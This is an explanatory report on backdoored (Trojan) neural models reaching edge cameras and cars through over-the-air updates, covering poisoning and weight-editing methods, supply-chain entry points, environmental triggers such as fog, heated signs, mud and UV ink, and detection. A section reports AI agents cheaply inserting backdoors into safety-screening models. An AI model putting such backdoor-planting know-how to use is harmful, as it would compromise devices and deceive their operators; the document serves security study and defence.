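# Trojan models in over-the-air updates to edge devices: triggers, detection and attestation

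## Edge models, their updates and hidden triggers

An edge device runs a neural network close to its sensors instead of sending the data to a distant server. Many security cameras, cars, drones, phones and wearable heart monitors work this way. The trained network, called a model, learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. Manufacturers replace these models remotely through over-the-air (OTA) updates, often without the owner noticing. The same route can deliver a Trojan, or backdoored, model, which works correctly until a particular condition, the trigger, appears, and then gives the output an attacker chose.

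The reasons for running models on edge devices are mostly practical. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, point to real-time decisions, privacy, lower bandwidth and the ability to run offline. Bandwidth alone can be reason enough, since a single 4K security camera produces up to 56 megabits of compressed video a second (Ryu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *DIALER*). But the model has to be small. Microcontrollers, the smallest edge devices, have a few tens or hundreds of kilobytes of working memory (Darvishi, 2026, *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices*). A roadside camera has more memory than that, but far less than a data centre.

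### Why the models change so often

Small models cope badly with data drift, which occurs when the images reaching a camera no longer resemble those in the model's training set because the season has changed, someone has tilted the camera, or new kinds of vehicle have appeared on the road. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent footage. *EdgeSync* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this continually and reports an accuracy gain of about 10% over traditional approaches and about 3.4% over existing methods.

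Some researchers question the need for retraining. Ryu and colleagues used a compact vision model with 21 million parameters, pretrained on about 1.7 billion images, and did not retrain it. It reached 88.8% average accuracy on four driving datasets and beat the retraining systems by up to 16%, with much less computing. But it labelled 41.0% of the trucks as cars, so an owner who switched to such a model would probably still want to send corrections through the update channel.

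Companies also ship new models to edge devices through software updates. Microsoft's *AI components release information* lists new versions of Phi Silica, a language model that runs on Copilot+ PCs, for 25 April, 28 May and 26 June 2025. Microsoft's *KB5096570* (2026) describes a version from the following year that downloads and installs automatically through Windows Update. The company comma, whose camera-based device helps drive ordinary cars, shipped an entirely new driving model with its software release *openpilot 0.11*.

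A hypothetical road authority owns 10,000 roadside cameras. Each camera classifies one frame a second (empty road, car, truck, pedestrian and so on) and receives a new model every month. Together the cameras make 864 million classifications a day, or roughly 26 billion between updates, and people see hardly any of them.

### A file of numbers

What reaches the cameras each month is mostly a long list of numbers, the weights. The network works in layers, and layer $i$ computes

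$$a_i = \phi(W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_{i-1}$ is the output of the previous layer, $W_i$ and $b_i$ are weights set during training, and $\phi$ is a simple non-linear function. The first layer takes the pixels as input, and the last produces a score for each class.

A reviewer can search an ordinary program's source code for a line that compares today's date with another date, but a neural network has no such line. Any response to a date, a colour or a patch of glare is spread over many multiplications, which the network also uses for its normal task, such as telling trucks from cars. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls neural networks "essentially black boxes". TrojAI was a research programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Its test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with Trojans,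 so that other teams could try to identify which had them. Statistical analysis of the weights detected some Trojans, mainly in smaller models, but worked much less well on large ones.

### From new data to a running model

A model update passes through seven stages: new data, fine-tuning, conversion to a compact format, signing, staged rollout, verification on the device, and loading.

In Dong and colleagues' system, the edge side ranks recent frames from the field by how uncertain the current model was about them and how fresh they are, then uploads only the top-ranked ones. A much larger "teacher" model in the cloud labels these frames, and the system treats the labels as true. *ECCO* (2025) describes the same loop as standard for camera networks. The loop works without anyone looking at the images or labels, which saves a great deal of money but also removes a human check.

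The trainer then fine-tunes last month's weights on the new labelled frames, which takes far less compute than training from scratch. This month's model therefore starts with whatever was already in those weights, good or bad.

The trained model is usually too big for the device, so engineers compress it. Common methods include pruning, which removes weights that matter little, and quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits, often as a small integer (Raghuwanshi, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026, *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks*). A converter then packs the model into a format that the device can run, such as the FlatBuffer files of TensorFlow Lite Micro, so any test run before conversion was on a different file. Darvishi warns that quantization changes the model's numerical behaviour, so engineers must validate the model again afterwards.

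Signing uses two cryptographic tools. The first, a hash function, turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash (256 bits in the widely used SHA-256). Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash, so the hash identifies the exact file.

A digital signature ties that fingerprint to its maker. The maker computes the signature from the hash using a private key, which it keeps secret. The manufacturer stores the matching public key in every camera, and the camera uses it to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this hash. The public key doesn't need to be secret, because it is of no practical use for producing new signatures. In an update, the signature typically covers a manifest, a small file that lists the model's hash, its version and the devices it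 suits. The internet standards body IETF has a standard for such updates called SUIT. *TinyML Security* (2024) reports a version for small devices that takes up about 55 KB, including the network software and the cryptography, so even very modest hardware can check signatures.

Few operators send a new model to every device at once. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes canary deployment, in which a small fraction of the traffic goes to the new version while the old one stays active. The road authority might start with 100 cameras, watch them for two days, go on to 1,000, and then update the rest. comma similarly put its new driving model into openpilot's "nightly" test version before the general release. Such a trial catches a plainly broken model, but it cannot catch a fault whose trigger never occurs at the first 100 junctions during those two days.

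Each camera then recomputes the hash of what it has received, compares it with the one in the manifest, and checks the manifest's signature. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) reports a median time of 4.4 milliseconds for both checks on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, using signed packs of text for an offline AI system. The device rejected a pack with one altered passage, because the hash no longer matched, and another with an edited manifest, because the signature was no longer valid. By themselves, though, such checks stop only attacks on integrity, meaning changes to content that someone has already signed.

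In the last stage, the device loads the update. Some devices replace only the model file, while others replace the whole software stack, including the model. *Integration of TinyML and LargeML* (2025) distinguishes these as model updates and firmware updates. *Device management and network connectivity as missing elements in TinyML landscape* (2023) gives an example of a firmware update for a motion sensor. The sensor's operators traced odd readings to an up-and-down movement that the model had no class for. They recorded examples in the laboratory, added the class, and compiled the retrained model into new firmware that they could send to the device remotely. After such an upgrade, the device restarts and reconnects to its server. Secure boot extends the checking beyond loading by verifying signatures during start-up, and remote attestation extends it further by having the device prove to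 a distant server what it holds.

### What makes a model a Trojan

Suppose an attacker wants the cameras to report trucks as empty road whenever some trigger is present. The attacker needs two sets of training examples. One is the ordinary set of $n$ clean frames $x_i$ with their correct labels $y_i$. The other holds $m$ frames $\tilde{x}_j$ that contain the trigger, with labels $\tilde{y}_j$ of the attacker's choosing. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the training problem as a sum over both:

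$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_j),\tilde{y}_j\big)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of all the weights, $f_\theta(x)$ is the class scores the model gives frame $x$, and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as those scores move away from the label. Training adjusts the weights to make the total loss as small as possible.

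The first sum is the objective of honest training. The attacker adds the second, which covers only frames containing the trigger. As long as the trigger is distinguishable from ordinary scenery and the network has some spare capacity, reducing one sum hardly raises the other, and training can make both small. Clean accuracy, the share of correct outputs on frames without the trigger, therefore stays close to that of an honest model. The attacker wants to keep it there because a buyer who tests the model and finds it poor will reject it. Guo and colleagues therefore treat near-equal accuracy on clean data as a requirement of the attack.

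Their other requirement is a high attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If $T(x)$ is frame $x$ with the trigger added, $t$ is the attacker's label and $F_\theta$ returns the class with the highest score, then

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\Pr\big[F_\theta(T(x))=t \;\big|\; y\neq t\big]$$

The condition $y\neq t$ excludes frames that already belong to the attacker's class. If that class is "empty road" and 60% of the test frames show one, a clean model that classifies every frame correctly would score 60% without this condition. For models that locate objects, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) widens the measure to any intended misbehaviour, such as a missed detection. Both versions measure success per triggered input, not how often the trigger appears, so a Trojan with a 99% success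 rate can have a trigger that appears only once a year.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) popularised the idea in *BadNets*. They first trained a network to classify handwritten digits, but to report each digit as the next one up whenever a small bright mark appeared in the corner of the image. It mislabelled over 99% of the marked digits as intended, while its error on clean digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained without the trigger. In the digit experiments, however, clean error rose slightly as the share of triggered images in the training set grew. They then moved to American traffic signs, with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The Trojan network classified 90.3% of the stop signs with the square as speed limits, and its clean accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the baseline. Inside this network the researchers found groups of neurons that fired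 only when the trigger was present, but they found them by comparing responses to clean and triggered images, which a defender who does not know the trigger cannot do. The Trojan also partly survived retraining. After a simulated customer had retrained the network's final layers on Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones. This may be the paper's most worrying result for a fleet that fine-tunes last month's weights every month, because a Trojan could persist from one update to the next.

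Stickers are only one kind of trigger. The TrojAI team also built models that responded to a colour cast over the entire image, much like a photo filter, and rain, heat or the time of day could probably serve as triggers too. A more basic problem was that when a network consistently gets one class wrong, it can be hard to tell whether someone planted the error or the training was bad. This led to false alarms throughout the programme.

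Suppose the road authority's June model is a Trojan. The attacker could have acted before signing, between signing and installation, or on the cameras themselves. If it was before signing, the hash matches on all 10,000 cameras, and the signature is valid because the maker signed this file. The first 100 cameras perform as well as they did in May. Oesch and colleagues observe that such a model will pass provenance checks, which leaves behavioural testing as the main way to detect it, and that no finite set of test inputs can rule out a trigger that nobody tried. If the trigger occurs in one frame in a million, a test set of 50,000 ordinary frames has about a 95% chance of containing no example of it, while it will appear about 864 times a day across the fleet.

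## Where a Trojan model can enter the update path

An attacker can insert a Trojan model before the maker signs the update, between signing and installation, or on the device itself. The point of entry determines how much the attacker must control and whether the device can detect the Trojan model. Nobody has publicly reported a Trojan model that reached devices through an OTA update. But criminals have used build systems and update channels to spread ordinary malware, and researchers have planted Trojans in models taken from real apps, so each part of such an attack has been documented separately.

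### Before signing

An attacker who influences the file before the maker signs it needs neither the maker's private key nor access to the cameras. The least ambitious way to do this is through the training data. Someone who parks an oddly painted truck under one of the road authority's cameras controls the frames but not the labels. The teacher model would probably still recognise a truck, and the new model would learn nothing false. An attacker who can write to the storage where labelled frames are kept for training can change both frames and labels, which is all a Trojan's training objective requires. Banerjee, writing on the integrity of AI systems, notes that poisoned examples need not leave obvious traces in the finished model.

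The maker may also import the Trojan with a pretrained model. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft's security researchers, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. A camera maker that starts from a checkpoint from an unknown source takes a similar risk. Fine-tuning on clean road footage may not remove the Trojan, since the traffic-sign Trojan in *BadNets* partly survived retraining.

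An attacker with more access can change the weights directly instead of the data. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) name an insider with write access to the weights as the main worry for companies that develop their own models. An outsider could get the same access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, according to Microsoft guidance reported in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026).

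Attackers do break into build systems. On 1 June 2026 a worm called Miasma poisoned 32 packages published under a Red Hat name on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* explains that the attackers had hijacked the credentials an automated build system uses to publish its packages. The malicious packages therefore carried SLSA signatures, which are meant to record where a package came from and how it was built. In November, two releases of Microsoft's agent-framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, turned out to contain a credential stealer. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that it took access tokens for Azure, Azure DevOps and GitHub Actions as soon as Python started. Many companies use the last two to build and release their software, so a thief with such tokens could tamper with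 a model before it is signed. Neither attack altered a model, however; both planted malicious code in software packages.

If someone altered a model at this stage, the cameras would not detect the change, and the maker's own build records would list the altered model's hash. Even if the maker checked which model every camera was running, the results would match those records.

### Between signing and installation

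If an attacker controls only the update server, the cameras will reject any model or manifest altered after the maker signed it. The attacker can still withhold an update or, if the cameras lack rollback protection, offer an old model that the maker once signed. An attacker who also steals the private key can sign a Trojan model, and the cameras will accept it. The maker's build records will contain no model with that hash, but the maker will discover the mismatch only by checking which models the cameras hold.

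All this assumes that the device checks a signature the attacker cannot produce. *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a vulnerability disclosure by the security research group AHA!, reports that robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree lack such a check. Unitree encrypts its firmware updates with a symmetric cipher, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, and the material for that key is stored in the robot's update software. Anyone who extracts it can make an update that the robot will accept as Unitree's. The field labelled as a signature in the update file holds only an MD5 hash, which anyone can recompute after changing the contents. An attacker could therefore overwrite the robot's entire operating system, including any model stored there. AHA! suggests replacing the scheme with real signature verification.

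The official record of the flaw, reproduced in GCVE (2026), covers all of Unitree's products as of 26 February 2026, but according to the record there was no publicly documented way to insert a poisoned update without the owner's knowledge. AHA! rates the severity at 7.8 out of 10, assuming that the attacker has local access and that a user takes some action. To reach robots in the field at will, an attacker would also need a flaw in how Unitree delivers updates.

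In another case, attackers did gain control of the delivery. In June 2026 the security company Kaspersky found malware on car head units, the built-in screens for navigation and music, that ran Android with software from the Chinese company DoFun. Kaspersky's *The invisible passenger in your car* traces every observed infection to TWCore, DoFun's legitimate update app. TWCore receives server messages that specify which packages to download, and one setting in those messages allows it to install apps that were not already on the device. This matters because Android normally accepts an update to an existing app only if the same developer signed it, but a new app can carry anyone's signature.

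The malware used the head units for ad fraud and turned them into a proxy network, which lets paying customers route their traffic through other people's internet connections. Kaspersky's *Botnet on the road* calls this the first documented case of malware reaching head units through an automatic firmware-update service. Kaspersky alerted DoFun, which later said it had fixed the security issues. DoFun claims on its website to have more than 30 million vehicle owners as users, which indicates how far the channel could reach, but Kaspersky doesn't give a count of infected cars.

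How the attackers gained control of the update messages remains unclear. The malicious packages were hosted on the same domain as the server that sends those messages. Their addresses contain dates from November 2024 to June 2026, so the channel may have carried malware for about nineteen months. The attackers could have broken into the update server or worked further upstream, through the people or systems that prepare DoFun's releases.

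Unitree exposed a key, and the DoFun channel delivered ordinary malware. Neither case involved a neural network, but an updater that will fetch and install an unwanted app could probably install an unwanted model too, since it handles both as files.

### On the device

An attacker who acts on the device must be able to overwrite the model file or the memory of the program that runs it. This usually takes physical access or a flaw in the device's software, and unless the attack can be automated, the attacker has to repeat it on each camera. A camera that verifies the model's hash only at installation will load the replaced file, but one that repeats the check at every start will reject it. Neither check detects a change to the weights in working memory after loading, because the stored file stays the same. A restart erases the change and most of the evidence. Some Trojans use memory faults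 as their trigger.

The best evidence on how well products protect their models comes from phones. *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) examined 116 Android apps that contained neural networks and found 54 in which an attacker could easily swap the model for a Trojan version, including apps for face authentication and traffic-sign detection. The attack altered compiled models without their training data and used everyday objects as triggers. The paper reports a success rate of 93.5% on photographs from 30 users. However, the Trojan recognised 89.3% of the regularly shaped triggers present, which is closer to the attack success rate as defined earlier. It slowed each classification by less than 2 milliseconds and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4%. In one of the paper's examples, a trespasser holding the right object could walk into a prohibited area undetected by the smart camera guarding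 it.

DeepPayload adds new parts to the model, so anyone who compares the model's structure with that of the original will find them. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* with BARWM, an attack that changes only the weights. They collected 38,387 apps and extracted 89 models. On the models they understood well enough to attack, BARWM's success rate was on average 12.50% higher than DeepPayload's, and the models kept more of their normal performance.

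However, BARWM's triggers are less suited to a roadside camera. A separate network generates a different, nearly invisible pattern for each image, so the attacker more or less has to edit the image file. The older attack is more relevant to cameras in this respect, because holding up an object in front of a lens is much easier.

Developers had left the model files in the 54 apps unprotected, but that doesn't show that an outsider could reach those files on other people's phones. Changing a model inside an Android app invalidates the developer's signature on the package, so an attacker must either persuade people to install a repackaged copy or have enough control of the phone to get around the signature check. The survey is five years old, and some of those developers may have encrypted their models since.

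### The falling cost of a Trojan

Until recently, planting a Trojan in someone else's model took some expertise. DeepPayload required reverse-engineering tools, and BARWM required new training images and retraining. In November 2026, several groups reported that AI agents can now do much of this work.

Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanMaxxing*, gave the task to agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two of Anthropic's AI models. The targets were five open vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and answer in text. Three of them screen images for unsafe content, and the other two answer questions about documents. The agents edited the weights directly, without any training. Their completed runs on the three screening models varied a good deal in size, but all were cheap:

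| Target model | Agent | Weights edited | Share of all weights | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | Opus 5.5 | 23,757 | 0.0027% | 132 | $22.52 |
| QwenGuard | Opus 5.5 | 712,463 | 0.019% | 122 | $15.07 |
| QwenGuard | Mythos 5.2 | 859,668 | 0.023% | 142 | $18.95 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Opus 5.5 | 632,831 | 0.015% | 58 | $9.80 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Mythos 5.2 | 13,829 | 0.0003% | 125 | $29.12 |

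On three public test sets, 93% to 100% of triggered images passed as safe. Performance on clean images changed by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Trojans in the document models succeeded on 78% to 100% of triggered images, and most failures occurred on tall, narrow receipts. Anthropic's safety filters blocked the Mythos agent on LlavaGuard, the only combination missing from the table.

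These triggers change each pixel by at most four brightness levels, and the attacker adds them to an image file before submitting it. That works against a website that screens uploads, but a roadside camera takes its own pictures, and ordinary sensor noise might well hide such a faint pattern.

Quantization is another obstacle for an attacker who targets edge devices. Dabholkar and colleagues converted the edited models to 8-bit and 4-bit precision and tested them on small samples. One of the two ShieldGemma Trojans survived both conversions intact. Most of the other edited models stopped producing the attacker's output but also began to answer clean images badly, which an ordinary acceptance test would reveal. One QwenGuard model lost its Trojan at 4-bit precision and still agreed with the unedited model on 98% of clean inputs, an exception to the researchers' conclusion that quantization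 either leaves the Trojan in place or ruins the model. A maker can't count on that result, and an attacker who knows the conversion settings could test them beforehand.

The screening models, with roughly one to four billion weights, are also much larger than a typical camera's classifier. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) targeted a more typical image classifier, ResNet-18, along with a tiny digit classifier and a small language model. They asked five AI models to insert Trojans by editing the weights, without seeing any task data or running the target. All five put a working Trojan into the digit classifier. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets, with a 100% attack success rate on each. Changing six weights was enough for the digit classifier.

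Zeng and colleagues' Lazarus technique targets language models that act as agents. The paper's opening example of a trigger is a date. Editing seven neurons made one such model emit the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of triggered test cases and in none of the normal ones. The attack was less reliable on a larger model, succeeding 51.0% of the time with the same 23 training examples and 83.7% with 2,393. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft has not seen any attacker use the technique.

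AI agents can also look for such edits. In Dabholkar and colleagues' study, an agent that could read the weights but not run the model flagged every Trojan model and no clean ones, without an original to compare them with. Zeng and colleagues' detector, which an agent built, caught 91.4% of the edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the clean ones. At that false-alarm rate, a maker that audited one clean model a month would wrongly flag about one a year, which seems tolerable. But both teams tested their detectors on the kind of edit they had made themselves, and a Trojan that entered through the training data may look quite different.

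Monthly retraining also makes a simple comparison with the previous version less useful. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of their language model on clean data, more than 99.99% of the weights changed. The Trojan that GPT-6 Astra later added to this model altered 0.02% of the weights. Counting changed weights would therefore not reveal the Trojan, although Zeng and colleagues advise looking for a few weight vectors that have changed by an unusually large amount.

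Making a Trojan has become easier, but none of these studies made it easier to get write access to the weights or the update channel. For small camera models, which are easy to retrain anyway, getting access was probably always the harder part.

### Trojan models and ordinary malware

An attacker who controls a device's updates can install ordinary malware, which can steal data, attack other machines and download new functions on demand. A Trojan in a truck classifier can only make the classifier give a wrong answer. The attackers in the DoFun case wanted advertising money and internet connections to rent out, and mislabelled trucks would have earned them nothing. Malware is clearly the better choice for criminals with these motives, who are probably the most common kind.

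But the argument assumes that the attacker controls the whole update. Someone who can write only to the store of labelled frames cannot put a program on the cameras, and a Trojan model may be the most they can achieve with that access. The same is true of an insider who is allowed to change the weights while other people review the code.

An attacker who could install either a malicious program or a Trojan model might still prefer the model if the aim is a particular wrong decision, such as letting certain trucks pass unrecorded. A malicious program could suppress those detections too, but a scanner or a reviewer might find its code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malware in model files, for which scanners exist, from poisoned weights, where the model has learned a conditional response and executes no malicious code. A Trojan model also leaves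 less to observe while the device is running. By default, the DoFun malware contacted its operators' server every 90 minutes, and Kaspersky warns that it could slow down the head unit and its internet connection. A Trojan that changes only existing weights needs no connection and no additional computing time. The weight audits described above reduce this advantage if makers carry them out.

A Trojan model that enters the update path before signing gets a valid signature, but so does any malware that enters at the same point, as the Miasma packages did. The Trojan model's advantage over malware is that it is harder to detect if someone later inspects the signed file. An inspector can read malicious code, whereas the weights of a Trojan model look much like those of any other model unless the inspector knows what to search for.

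Deniability seems to me the most persuasive of the Trojan's advantages.

When investigators find malware, the code proves that someone intended harm and may help identify who. Kaspersky linked the DoFun malware to a group called MoYu partly through a name that the programmers had left in the code. A camera's failure to detect a truck provides no such evidence, because models without Trojans often misjudge trucks too, and even the TrojAI researchers had trouble telling planted errors from bad training. Accidental error becomes a less plausible explanation if the failures are too regular, because an investigator who has kept the frames can replay them and look for what they have in common.

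Zeng and colleagues point out that if a device's model can run commands, a Trojan in it needs to produce only one short command, which then downloads and runs a program of any size. Until the trigger appears, the device holds no malware for a scanner to find.

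## Weather, heat and light as triggers

The trigger for a Trojan in a roadside camera has to come through the lens. Instead of holding up an object, an attacker can choose an environmental trigger, which is a condition of the surroundings such as weather, temperature or light.

### From the street to the pixels

The model in a camera receives an array of numbers from the sensor, and rain or heat can affect its output only by changing those numbers. In an ordinary camera, rain adds streaks, lowers contrast and makes the road shine. Heat barely shows in visible light, but a thermal-infrared camera records it as brightness. Automatic exposure brightens a dark scene before the model receives it, so at dusk the model's input may darken less than the scene does to a person in the street.

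Fog is easy to compare with a pasted patch, because the same formula describes both. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, write a poisoned image as a blend of the original and a trigger pattern:

$$\tilde{x}_u=(1-\alpha_u)\,x_u+\alpha_u\,z_u$$

Here $x_u$ is the brightness of the original image at pixel $u$, $z_u$ is the brightness of the pattern there, and $\alpha_u$ is the pattern's opacity, between 0 and 1. For a patch, $\alpha_u$ is 1 on a few pixels and 0 everywhere else, and it is the same in every image. The usual model of fog in computer vision sets $z_u$ to the brightness of the haze and the opacity to

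$$\alpha_u=1-e^{-\beta d_u}$$

where $d_u$ is the distance to the object at that pixel and $\beta$ is the density of the fog. With $\beta=0.02$ per metre, a fog with a visibility of roughly 150 metres, haze covers 18% of a truck 10 metres away and 63% of one at 50 metres. Fog therefore changes nearly every pixel by a different amount, and the amounts shift whenever the fog thickens or the truck comes closer. Anyone who wants to add artificial fog to a clear photograph needs to know how far away everything is. *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions* (2021) takes this information from the depth maps supplied with KITTI, a popular driving dataset.

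Fog can last for hours. At one frame a second, a camera takes 3,600 pictures in an hour, and a Trojan triggered by fog could misreport trucks in all of them. Fog can trigger the Trojan without anyone being in the street, whereas someone has to put up a sticker, and anyone who notices it can peel it off.

Despite these advantages, such triggers give the attacker less control. Fog, for example, varies in appearance, so the model has to learn to recognize it in all the forms it may take.

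### Why early triggers failed outdoors

Early attacks usually placed an identical patch in the same position in every poisoned training image. Li and colleagues tested how much this mattered, using a grey and black square of 3 by 3 pixels on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide. Moving the square by two or three pixels cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening it also reduced success sharply, though brightening it made little difference. Mirroring the whole image cut the rate to about 1%. The network had learned particular pixel values at a particular position, and a camera rarely reproduces either because its distance from a sticker and the lighting vary.

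To fix this, the researchers randomly flipped and shrank the poisoned images during training, and the trigger then worked 100% of the time even after mirroring. They also printed a few triggered images and photographed them from near and far. The new model misclassified all of these photographs as intended, while the old one did so for none. Similarly, *PTB: Robust Physical Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports success rates of 78% to 86% for three triggers on a set of face photographs, compared with 13% to 21% without such training.

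A moving car is a harder case because the view changes continuously and the car drives in and out of shadow. In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) presented BadLANE, an attack on the models that find lane markings for driver-assistance systems. Its trigger is a scatter of brown pixels without a fixed shape or position, so mud on the road or dirt on the lens can activate the backdoor. The team also adapted the trigger to sun, shadow, rain and snow during training.

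In the main test, the attacker wanted the model to report every lane 60 pixels to one side. The table compares two attacks on the lane detector LaneATT: BadLANE and an older attack triggered by traffic cones.

| Condition during the test | Traffic cones | BadLANE |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 94.18% | 94.43% |
| Trigger in another position | 55.30% | 86.52% |
| Different viewpoint | 64.10% | 94.41% |
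| Sunlight | 51.36% | 92.03% |
| Shadow | 52.41% | 94.07% |
| Rain | 78.55% | 93.78% |
| Snow | 60.29% | 92.42% |

These numbers are the share of lane points that landed within 20 pixels of where the attacker wanted them. On another of the four lane detectors, a plain white patch scored between 52.6% and 52.9% under every condition, including the one it was trained for. A score in the low fifties therefore probably means the trigger had no effect. If so, the cones failed almost completely in sunlight and shadow.

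Zhang and colleagues report that BadLANE improved on the older attacks by an average of 25.15%, measured in percentage points of attack success across four very different goals. It gained 61.16 points at making lanes disappear, 24.47 at shifting them, 14.53 at rotating them and only 0.45 at straightening them. The older attacks already scored 86% to 95% on straightening, presumably because most lanes in the dataset are nearly straight.

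Adapting the attack to weather and light raised its success rate on LaneATT under changed weather and light from 83.12% to 93.07%, but barely affected success under changed positions and viewpoints. Most of the improvement under changed positions and viewpoints came from the shapeless pattern, since a fixed brown patch reached only 71.25%.

The researchers then put the Trojan model on a JetBot, a small robot car with an NVIDIA Jetson Nano processor, and drove it along a straight indoor track at 1 km/h. The car left its lane in 90% to 95% of runs with mud-patterned stickers on the track, 75% to 85% of runs with a slightly dirty lens, and 5% to 10% of runs with a clean track and lens. Each condition had only 20 runs, so 5% is a single run. Although a slow robot on an indoor track is very different from a car in traffic, the experiment shows that a small edge device can run such a model and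 that a real camera can pick up its trigger.

Like the traffic-sign Trojan in *BadNets*, this one survived retraining. Fifty rounds of further training on clean images lowered its success rate by only 7.41%.

### Heat

Yin, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor*, planted Trojans in models that find cars and people in thermal-infrared images. Such cameras are useful in the dark, in smoke and in heavy rain. The researchers measured how their camera converted temperature into brightness and fitted a curve:

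$$p = 1.4221\times10^{-4}\,T^{4}-15.476$$

Here $p$ is the pixel value, from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and $T$ is the temperature in degrees Celsius. The formula gives a dark grey of about 56 at 26.6 °C and a near-white of about 245 at 36.8 °C. A difference of about ten degrees, which passers-by cannot see, therefore makes a large change in the model's input.

One heat trigger was a signboard with an electric heater that the attacker can switch on and off by remote control. It cost less than five dollars. In one version of the attack, a sign beside a car makes the detector miss that car or report it as a person. In the other, a sign at a fixed place affects all cars within a certain distance of it in the image, and this distance increases when the sign is hotter.

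The team first pasted grey blocks into existing thermal images. The attack success rate reached 98.21% when the aim was to have cars labelled as people, and 98.54% in one test where the aim was to have them go undetected. However, the success rate was only 52.83% when 1% of the training images were poisoned, compared with 92.50% at 5%.

The physical tests took place in a parking lot and at a traffic intersection, with air temperatures of 30 to 32 °C. For the sign beside a car, the success rate was 95.65% to 98.38% when the sign had the right temperature and 5.80% to 9.42% when it had the wrong one. For the fixed sign, it was 94.32% to 97.85% within the intended distance. The researchers split the clean frames from their recordings nine to one between training and validation, so the two sets showed much the same scenes, and the rates may be lower on a street the model has never seen. They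 worked with recorded video and report no test on an edge device.

In thermal images, a warm object against a cooler background is probably a more reliable trigger than high air temperature. A hot day warms the road, the walls and the parked cars together, and many thermal cameras rescale each frame so that the warmest point is white and the coldest black. This rescaling removes much of the difference between a hot day and a mild one, but it better preserves the contrast between a warm object and its background.

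The weather can still interfere with the trigger. Yin and colleagues also trained a version that responds to a sign at or below 26.6 °C. In January, an unheated sign would be that cold all day, so the Trojan might stay active.

### Rain, fog and drops on the lens

In *WBA* (2026), Wang, Shen and colleagues use weather as the trigger to attack semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. They report that poisoning a small part of the training data gave a high success rate for several combinations of classes and weather conditions. Their triggers are simulated, and real rain varies more than most simulations. Li and colleagues' experiment with the shifted square suggests that a trigger learned in one form may not always work in another.

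If a Trojan responds to a peculiarity of simulated rain, such as streaks of a certain length, a test with real rain may not activate it, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

Raindrops on the lens are a more local weather trigger. A drop acts as a small extra lens that blurs part of the image, and it can land anywhere and take almost any shape. BadLANE's trigger can vary just as freely in position and shape, and its results with a dirty lens suggest that drops could work on a real device too. But because drops are transparent, the model would have to learn their blur rather than a characteristic colour like that of mud. A drop may also run off within seconds, while dirt stays until someone cleans the lens.

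A Trojan triggered by bad weather is hard to notice because ordinary models also fail in bad weather. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) tested several models on street scenes with artificial weather. The performance of every segmentation model fell by at least 30% in heavy fog and by almost 60% in strong rain. Object detectors did better, but their performance still fell by at least 12% in an extreme cloudburst of 200 mm an hour. Newer models probably do better, but an operator who finds that a camera missed three trucks during a storm still has little reason to suspect an attack.

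Errors that are too regular could still reveal the Trojan, but the operator needs enough correctly labeled rainy frames to spot them, and few operators are likely to collect such frames.

### Light and fluorescent ink

*Reflection Backdoor* (2020) was an early attempt to use a natural effect of light as a trigger, in this case reflections like those on window glass. The attack worked on digital images. *FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) classes it among attacks that are infeasible in the real world and proposes one in which the attacker controls the light.

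Researchers painted a red heart on traffic signs, to look like common graffiti, using ink that is transparent until an ultraviolet lamp makes it glow. The model reads the sign correctly when the lamp is off, but turning it on can make the model overlook the sign, misread it as a stop sign or, if the attacker has prepared a blank board, report a stop sign where there is none.

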